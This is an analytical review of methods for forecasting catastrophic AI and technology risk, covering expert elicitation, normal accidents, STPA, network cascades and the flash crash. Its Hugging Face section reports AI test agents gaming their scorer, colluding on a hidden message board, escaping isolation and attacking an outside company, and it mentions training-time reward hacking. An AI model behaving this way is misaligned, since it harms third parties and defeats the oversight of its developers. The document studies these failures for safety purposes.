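For each scenario, they multiplied four risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Like Carlsmith, they divided the attack into necessary steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplied the probabilities of those steps. They estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using threat reports, past cases and experts' corrections.

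To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what each risk factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers, then estimated again. This took so much work that for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts.

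Finally, they turned the answers into probability distributions and drew from them at random many times to get a distribution of annual losses. Each draw took all its values from one expert, unlike the draws in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which mixed different people's answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their results for extreme losses show why. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts gave more weight to very large losses, but the simulated experts did not. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated experts failed to capture the humans' growing uncertainty about extreme losses. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and less lopsided ranges than the original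 estimates, which lowered the average.

The human experts' ranges may be too narrow as well. Slovic and colleagues reported that when people give a range they are supposed to be 98 percent sure of, the true value falls outside it 20 to 50 percent of the time. To reduce this error, the cyber study's procedure lets experts state their own confidence, but nobody can yet check how well this worked for AI systems that did not exist when the experts answered.

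Even perfect ranges would cover only the nine scenarios. A wide range for ransomware damage allows for unusually bad ransomware, but it assigns no probability to a kind of attack that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues can reply that they chose representative scenarios, so a new attack that resembles one of the nine is partly covered, and they expect to revise and replace the models as criminals change their methods. But favouring common past attacks makes the list less likely to include an unprecedented one. All nine scenarios also begin with a human attacker, so they exclude an AI system that attacks without anyone asking it to.

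Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, considers larger catastrophes, which could mean several million deaths. He maps routes to harm for six kinds of risk, including biological weapons and gradual loss of control over AI, without assigning probabilities. He chose the six because people already discuss them often. That is a sensible start, but a list chosen this way can't show how much the existing discussion has missed.

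### Writing the missing scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) treats the missing scenarios as the main problem. It divides possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. It proposes that teams write detailed scenarios to move events out of the first group, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the estimates, and the teams would repeat the process.

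Carpenter and colleagues cite an American terrorism insurance programme as their precedent. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing north-east at a given speed. An insurer can answer by counting the buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. But it doesn't have to estimate how likely the scenario is, which is the hardest part of forecasting AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate that too, and the terrorism exercise gives little reason to think they can do it well.

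They also want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This seems wise, because a vivid scenario can distort a forecast, just as a missing one can. Slovic and colleagues warned that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Their example was the early debate over genetic engineering, in which scientists raised remote dangers and then regretted it as the public grew alarmed. Underwriters who read a detailed story about AI could overestimate its probability for the same reason, even if they had no part in writing it.

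Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't eliminate the deepest uncertainty. Each new scenario leaves one fewer unimagined event, but doesn't show how many remain or how likely they are. The rate at which the teams find new scenarios might give a clue. If the tenth round of writing produced as many serious new dangers as the first, the list of scenarios would be far from complete. If it produced none, the teams might have found nearly all the dangers or just run out of ideas.

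## Accidents among parts that work as designed

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that for some technologies no list of accident scenarios could be complete. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small faults in these systems will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody planned for and that the operators can't understand in time. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may still be rare. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

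### Three Mile Island

The trouble started when the pumps that normally helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped working. Backup pumps came on, but no water got through because workers had left valves in the pipes closed after maintenance two days earlier. Pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

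The operators didn't know that the valve was still open. A light on the control panel had gone out, which seemed to mean that the valve was closed, but the light only tracked the electrical signal to close it. A gauge also suggested that the reactor had too much water, because steam was pushing the remaining water up to where the gauge measured it. The operators were trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the harm was far from society-wide.

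Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected, which did not include this combination. Each fault was ordinary, and cutting back the water would have been sensible if the reactor had really been too full.

Perrow explained the accident by two properties of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means that the parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a new timetable in one department may unexpectedly disrupt another, but the departments have months to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, since if it bursts, the flood comes fast but follows a predictable path. Perrow expected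 normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. He also thought that such systems need two incompatible kinds of management, because operators need freedom to improvise when faults combine strangely but strict, rehearsed procedures when there is no time to think.

Perrow therefore held that complexity makes accidents more likely and their course harder to predict. But his theory does forecast which kinds of system will have accidents. It doesn't give a rate, and "sooner or later" could mean ten years or ten thousand. He nevertheless concluded that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because the worst accidents would be so large.

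### Why a fourth safeguard may not help

Engineers usually protect dangerous systems with several safeguards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports Perrow's complaint that analysts often multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk.

Suppose a system has three independent barriers against disaster, and each fails 1 percent of the time. The probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that there is also a common cause, such as a fire or a power cut, that disables all three barriers at once with a probability of one in a thousand. The probability of total failure becomes

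0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. The common cause has made total failure about a thousand times more likely.

Tests of the individual barriers would probably miss the common cause. It raises each barrier's failure rate from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent, so someone who tried one barrier a thousand times would expect 11 failures instead of 10 and would attribute the difference to chance. Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind would not help much. It would cut the probability of total failure to one in a hundred million if the barriers were independent, but with the common cause the probability stays at about one in a thousand. Halving the probability of the common cause would help far more, because it would roughly halve the probability of total failure.

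In this case the simple model errs in a known direction, and one extra term corrects it. That term is hard to estimate because the common cause may be something nobody has thought of, as the fire at Browns Ferry was. (Cascades need different mathematics.) Perrow went further and argued that safeguards can create new interactions. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to a reactor near Detroit as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel.

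### Dangerous systems with good records

Perrow placed industries on his two dimensions largely by judgement, and there is still no standard way to measure either. This makes his theory hard to refute. After an accident, an analyst can usually find a surprising interaction. If a plant runs for decades without an accident, a defender of the theory can say that it was less complex than it looked, or that the accident is still to come. A fair test would have people rate many systems before seeing their accident records.

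The accident at Three Mile Island was more predictable than it seems. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse at another plant, but the company did not pass his warning on to its customers before the accident.

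Kroll and colleagues think that people knew about the hazards before disasters of this kind and failed to act for organisational, political and economic reasons. They consider it a misconception that such disasters are freak accidents arising from unforeseeable interactions. If they are right, complexity is less of an obstacle to forecasting than Perrow thought. But investigators who begin with a disaster will nearly always find that someone had given a warning. To judge how useful those warnings were, they would also have to count similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

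Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged Perrow in a different way. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which ran dangerous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. The researchers found constant training, overlapping checks, and rewards for people who reported their own mistakes. They also found that crews could switch between the two kinds of management that Perrow thought incompatible. A carrier's crew followed strict routines most of the time, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, even a junior sailor.

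A good safety record is less reassuring when the accident would be rare anyway. If a plant had a 10 percent chance of a meltdown each year, it would have only a 4 percent chance of running for 30 years without one, so a clean 30-year record makes such a high risk implausible. But if the chance were 1 percent a year, the plant would have a 74 percent chance of a clean record, and 1 percent a year is far too high for an accident that could kill millions.

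The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, where the worst accident would have devastated whole societies. Sagan thought this history should be easy for high-reliability theory to explain, since the armed forces took great care and had never started a nuclear war by accident. But he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin instead signalled that nuclear-armed fighters should take off. An officer stopped the planes by driving onto the runway.

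Another of Sagan's cases involved a safeguard that added to the danger. In 1968, a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, near a radar station built to detect Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a bomber overhead so that, if commanders lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the station was still standing. If the weapons had exploded near the station, commanders could have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

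Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted this record better. He added that organisations learn badly from near misses because people have reasons to hide them. But the record can also support the high-reliability theorists, because something stopped the chain of events every time. The near misses suggest that safeguards failed more often than their designers expected, but they do not show how likely all the safeguards were to fail at once.

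### Accidents as failures of control

Perrow's accidents begin with faults in components, however small. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an accident can happen when no component has failed. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its sensors picked up a jolt when the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and turned off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Such jolts were normal, and the software followed its specification. The mistake was that nobody had told the programmers to make the software ignore the early signal.

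Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, who may be an operator, a computer or a regulator, gives commands to keep a process within safe limits and receives feedback about its state. Accidents happen when the commands are wrong for the situation, often because the controller's model of the process is out of date or mistaken.

Her method for finding such problems in advance is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Three Mile Island can illustrate its four steps, although hindsight makes the right answers easy to find.

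1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. At Three Mile Island, the loss was a melted core, and the dangerous state was a core without enough cooling water.
2. They draw the control structure, which includes who or what can give each command and what feedback comes back. The operators could reduce the flow of emergency water, and they relied on the gauge and the light.
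3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to fail to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Reducing the flow is dangerous if the core is short of water.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might do this anyway. The operators might think that the reactor was full, because the gauge did not measure the water in the core and the light did not show the valve's real position.

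Analysts using STPA could have found the danger without listing the closed valves or the failed pumps, because the method starts from the dangerous command and works backwards. But analysts can still overlook a command or draw the control structure wrongly. STPA helps a forecaster make a better list of dangers, but it doesn't estimate how likely a loss is.

Kroll and colleagues apply this way of thinking to an AI model that American health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past care to measure illness. Less money tended to be spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Better predictions of cost would not have fixed this, because the harm came from using predicted cost to measure illness in a society where spending was unequal.

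In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) try to quantify such interactions. Their example is an AI system that helps operators transfer liquid hydrogen fuel to ships. It predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. The usual risk equation treats both additions as improvements because it focuses on component failures. It leaves out whether the operators understand the AI and whether their employer values speed over safety.

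Flehmig and colleagues therefore add a variable for how well the AI, the operators and the organisation work together. Values below 1 lower the estimated risk, and values above 1, up to a maximum of 2, raise it. Their case study is qualitative, so it does not show that anyone can measure this variable reliably. The maximum also looks much too low. If the variable works as a multiplier, bad interactions can at most double the risk, whereas the common cause in the example of the three barriers raised it a thousandfold.

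### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was far from catastrophic, but the incident is a useful test of these theories because outside researchers could read the agents' messages and reasoning. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

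OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it turned off some of their usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

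Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages on an internal service that supplied software to many agents, and others soon replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They split the work of fooling the program that would score them, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. On 11 July, after one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others joined the attack within hours. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 already active on the message board.

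Most of them were looking for clues to how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scoring program would check their method. As far as METR could tell, it did not, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. These findings are somewhat uncertain because METR had to use AI agents to analyse most of the records and found that those agents made mistakes.

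Perrow's theory explains part of what happened. OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. METR thought the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. The two failures of isolation also had a common cause. Weaknesses in one shared service let the agents both contact one another and reach the internet. OpenAI now plans several controls that do not depend on any single service.

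But the operators at Three Mile Island did not understand what they were doing, whereas many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, but none that tried to alert a human.

OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour by individual agents during training. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but was rewarded after it found a way to copy the original. In one of the training runs for the model that drove the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave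 as intended) as a failure of security.

Most plausibly, individual misbehaviour caused the incident and interaction among the agents made it much larger. One agent had already tried to escape alone on 8 May, so some would probably have tried even without the message board. The board would have been mostly harmless if the agents had not tended to cheat.

Leveson's theory better explains OpenAI's failure to stop the agents, because the people who could have stopped the tests misunderstood the system. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents in an earlier run of the same test were using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It fixed the weakness they had used and restarted the tests two days later, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents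 did not understand how important the message board was. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The coupling was tight during the attack, but people had about two months beforehand to intervene.

Whether anyone foresaw the incident depends on how narrowly one describes it. One of METR's investigators titled a post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) took the incident's main lesson to be that AI agents can act in ways people would never have expected. The cyberattack scenarios of Murray and colleagues all began with a human attacker, so they would not have included it.

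But the general kind of behaviour was familiar. A decade earlier, OpenAI had published research on models that cheat to earn rewards. In May 2026, its agents left one another messages on the shared service, reached the internet without permission, and used Hugging Face credentials that they found online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Someone who knew about them in June could reasonably have predicted another escape, though not its date or route. Predicting this would have been harder at the time than it looks now, because OpenAI found much of the evidence by searching the records of millions of runs after it knew what to look for.

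### Random errors and shared errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the failures of more capable AI will look like industrial accidents or like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that gives a different answer each time has a lot of variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If bias² is 0.03 and variance is 0.01, error-incoherence is 25 percent. A better model with a bias² of 0.001 and a variance of 0.004 has only an eighth of the total error, but its error-incoherence is 80 percent.

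Hägele and colleagues gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance between attempts. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second result was noisy. They concluded that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

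Critics doubt that the measurements support this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model would count as extremely incoherent, but its errors would be small enough for it to pursue a harmful goal very well. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the main experiment leaves the conclusion open. One problem is that questions that need more reasoning tend to be harder. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones were still less consistent. A commenter writing as one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

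The distinction between bias and variance matters for safeguards even if the paper's conclusion is wrong. Suppose a company uses three copies of one AI model to watch for attacks, and each copy misses 1 percent of them. If the misses are random, all three copies will miss one attack in a million. If the same 1 percent of attacks always fool the model, that shared bias is a common cause of failure, so all three copies will miss one attack in a hundred and the second and third add nothing. Random errors are harder to predict individually, but repeated checks can catch them.

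The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem closer to the second case. About 95 percent of them were copies of one research model, and nearly all the agents on the message board joined the attack once it began. Many worked towards the same unintended goal for days. This is only one incident, and it involved newer models and much longer tasks than those in *The Hot Mess of AI*, but it is a reason not to assume that the errors of AI agents will cancel out.

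## How failures spread through connected systems

Even parts with no common cause of failure can make one another fail in a cascade. The cascade's size depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R, and we use the same letter here.

### One number and a threshold

The first failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average total is

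1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

When R is 0.5, the average cascade has 2 failures, and when R is 0.9, it has 10.

Engineers who know R to within 0.05 can make a good forecast in the first case, because the average must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. In the second case, it could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. The same error in R has a much larger effect on the forecast when R is close to the threshold of 1.

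Engineers who put their best guess for R into the formula will also underestimate the expected number of failures. If R is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the expected number is the average of 6.7 and 20, or about 13, but the best guess of 0.9 gives 10. With the same uncertainty around 0.5, the estimate is only 1 percent too low. This supports the claim that simple models underestimate the danger, but the underestimate is large only near the threshold.

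Even someone who knows R exactly can't predict how large a particular cascade will be. If many parts each have a small, independent chance of failing next, and R is 0.9, then 41 percent of first failures cause no others. The average cascade still contains 10 failures because a few cascades are very long, and the standard deviation is 30. When R is 0.5, the standard deviation is only 2.

If R is above 1, a cascade in an unlimited system may never stop, with a probability of 18 percent when R is 1.1 and 94 percent when R is 3. A forecaster can therefore be confident that a system far below the threshold will contain its failures, and nearly as confident that one far above it won't. The case against simple forecasts depends on the premise that catastrophe turns on details nobody can predict, which in this model is mostly false except near the threshold.

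The model assumes that R stays constant. In practice, R falls as vulnerable parts run out or people intervene, and it rises if the surviving parts have to take over the work of the failed ones, as happens in power grids.

### Whether more connections mean more risk

Kolt and colleagues write that the more connected an AI system is to other systems, the more vulnerable those systems are to its failures. The best-known mathematical results on networks support this claim only under certain conditions.

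The ecologist Robert May gave the claim its classic support in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972). Many ecologists then believed that ecosystems with more species were more stable. May imagined *n* species, each of which would return to its normal numbers after a disturbance if it lived alone, and linked them at random. If *C* is the share of possible links that exist, and *s* is the typical strength of a link compared with how strongly each species recovers by itself, a large system almost certainly returns to balance after a small disturbance when

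s√(nC) < 1,

and almost certainly does not when the left side is greater than 1. With 100 species and a tenth of the possible links, the system is stable as long as *s* is below 0.32. With 400 species, *s* has to be below 0.16.

So adding species or links makes a random system less stable. But with May's result, a forecaster can still predict whether the system is stable from three numbers, without tracing its thousands of links, and the prediction becomes more reliable as the system grows. People sometimes read too much into the result. An unstable system may settle into a different balance instead of collapsing, and real ecosystems aren't random. May noted that a system would be more stable if its links were arranged in blocks, which resemble the insulated rooms in Simon's building.

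The sociologist Duncan Watts found in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002) that extra connections can also stop a cascade. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) describes his model as a simple account of how fads and rumours spread, but it applies equally well to failures. In the model, a node, such as a person, company or machine, fails permanently once the share of its neighbours that have failed passes a threshold.

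If the threshold is 18 percent, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent. A node with six neighbours survives a single failure. A cascade that starts with one failure therefore spreads mainly through nodes with five neighbours or fewer.

Watts's condition for a large cascade is again the branching condition, where R is now the number of further vulnerable nodes that each vulnerable node brings down. In a large random network with this threshold, R is 0.5 if nodes have half a connection each on average, because failures have few connections to spread along. With three connections each, R is 1.9. With eight, it falls to 0.3 because few nodes are still vulnerable to a single failure. Large cascades can happen only if the average number of connections is between about 1 and 5.8. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains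 that above the upper limit, the network is so dense that nodes rarely reach their thresholds.

Watts found that just below that limit, large cascades are very rare but spread to almost the whole network when they happen. He thought this kind of instability was especially hard to anticipate, because a network could survive hundreds of shocks and then collapse after one that looked no different.

The limits are less exact than they look. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulations of 10,000 nodes in which cascades sometimes swept the network where the theory predicted none, because failures could jump between clusters of vulnerable nodes. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), cascades are also possible under a wider range of conditions when nodes' thresholds vary. A forecaster who gave every node the average threshold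 could therefore wrongly conclude that a network was safe. In Watts's model, a cascade starts from a single local event, but *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) reports that the widespread adoption of new things in real data doesn't always start that way.

### Networks that depend on each other

May and Watts each studied a single network, while *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) considered two. Its example was a power network whose stations need computers to control them, and a communication network whose computers need power.

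In their model, each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if it is connected to the main cluster of its own network and its partner works. The researchers remove some nodes from the first network at random, which disables their partners in the second. This cuts other nodes off from the main cluster of the second network, so those nodes and their partners in the first network fail too. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

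A single random network in which nodes have four connections on average breaks up gradually as it loses nodes, and its main cluster disappears only when three quarters of them have gone. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse when about 39 percent of the nodes in one of them have gone. At that point, the share of nodes still working together drops from 31 percent to almost none. A single network that had lost the same share of its nodes would still have about 54 percent of its original nodes in its main cluster.

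Networks with a few very well-connected hubs are especially vulnerable when linked to each other. Hubs usually protect a single network against random failures because they hold it together, but in a linked pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node is cut off.

This supports the claim that dependence makes collapse more likely, and it is a reason to distrust a forecaster who studies each network separately. But Buldyrev and colleagues could calculate the point of collapse, which becomes sharper as the networks grow. With 10,000 nodes, the outcome depends on luck within a range roughly one percentage point wide. A forecaster who knew how the networks depend on each other would be uncertain only within that range. Those dependencies are hard to know, since real operators often discover what they depend on when it fails.

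Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that the abrupt collapse also requires strong dependence between the networks. If enough nodes can work without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again. Unlike dependence between the networks, having more connections within each one helps the pair survive damage in the same model.

Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that the effect of connections can depend on the size of the shock. They modelled banks that owe one another money, so a bank that can't pay passes its losses to its creditors. In their model, dense links between banks absorb small shocks but transmit large ones.

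In a simplified example, ten banks can each lose $10 million before failing, and one of them is hit by a loss of $60 million. If their debts spread the loss evenly over all ten, each loses $6 million and none fails. If the banks are linked only in pairs, the bank that was hit and its partner can absorb $20 million between them, so both fail. But if the loss is $150 million, all ten banks fail when it is spread evenly, and only two fail when they are linked in pairs.

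The economists assumed that every bank owes the same total however its debts are arranged. In practice, banks that feel safer because they have many partners might borrow more, which would weaken the protection against small shocks. Even so, the example undermines any general rule that connection is dangerous. It also shows why a long record of small shocks is a poor guide to large ones, since the dense network would have looked safer after each small shock.

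### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

These results come from mathematics and simulation. The best-documented cascade observed among automated agents is a brief collapse of US share prices in 2010. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and securities markets, published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, that September. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length and add their own analysis of trading records.

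At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were nervous and buyers already scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to keep the fund's sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. At first, other traders absorbed the sales, including high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. When the high-frequency traders also started selling, volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.

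Within 13 minutes the price of the contracts had fallen 5.1 percent, and orders to buy them had dropped to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Meanwhile, traders who profit from price gaps bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

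At 2:45, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for a while. By 3:08 most prices had returned to about where they started.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, had made it worse but hadn't caused it. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, said that there was no one culprit. The large sale, the shortage of buyers and the links between markets all contributed, so an investigator looking for a single broken part would have missed most of the explanation.

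The crash fits the view that grave losses can come from interactions, but in some ways it was less mysterious than one might expect from the models. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by the economists Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the traders who would normally buy. Someone who knew that model could have expected a crash of this kind, though not its date. The five-second pause also worked without anyone having to understand what was happening. The harm was far from society-wide, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events probably do little to impair markets' ability to allocate resources.

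### Different AI models, similar mistakes

The programs involved in the flash crash were much simpler than modern AI. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) worry that similar instability could become much worse if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of agents. They suggest using a variety of models, which would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

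Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60 percent of the time on average. In another set of 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

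Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and used different designs. Kim and colleagues concluded that models may be converging as they improve. If so, a safeguard that combines several models could become somewhat less useful as the models become more capable.

However, random choice is a low standard of comparison. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the same test would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because several models that gave the right answer would all be counted as making the same error. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model fails when the other does, which is what an engineer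 adding a second model as a safeguard most needs to know.

When one model marks another's work, it matters whether both would give the same wrong answer, because a marker that shares the mistake will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves.

They also simulated a job market in which twenty employers each ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If every employer had ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 percent. Treating the twenty decisions as independent would therefore greatly underestimate how many applicants get no interview. Not all of these applicants necessarily suffered from shared errors, since some may have been unsuitable and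 competent employers would also have agreed to reject them.

### Groups of AI agents

Hammond and colleagues collected evidence on what can go wrong when AI agents interact. Their observed cases include the flash crash and apparent collusion between pricing programs in the German petrol market. For newer AI, they relied mostly on experiments and conjecture.

In one experiment, researchers trained one model on US driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they said tell drivers to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Testing either model alone would have missed the problem, which supports the claim that parts that each work as designed can cause harm together. But anyone who compared the two sets of rules could have predicted the failure.

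A second experiment examined errors that build up gradually. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. This is a loss of roughly 6 percent of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which a simple model could forecast quite well. Some of the loss may be normal when an article is rewritten to be humorous or to suit teenagers, and the experiment included no human writers for comparison.

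The report also describes a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at every step, it would take 20 steps to reach a million agents and 21 to reach two million. Such a system is so far above the threshold that a forecaster could confidently predict the outcome without knowing which agent would pass the image to which.

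Chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results later, would damage forecasting the most. Mathematical studies have found it in simple learning programs that play abstract games, and in some of those settings it becomes the norm as the number of players grows. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had seen it in the most advanced AI systems.

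Warnings about AI agents in electricity grids and welfare systems are also still conjecture. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* reports on a study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems that worked through scenarios for both. Such scenarios can help engineers find dangerous connections, but they don't show how often agents would exploit or trigger them. Harmful behaviour has since been observed spreading among AI agents in the attack on Hugging Face, though most of those agents were copies of one model.

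### Warning signs before a collapse

If forecasts fail mainly near a threshold, it would help to know when a system is approaching one. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009) that many systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach a threshold. In the landscape picture, the ball rolls back more slowly after a push when it is near the edge of its valley.

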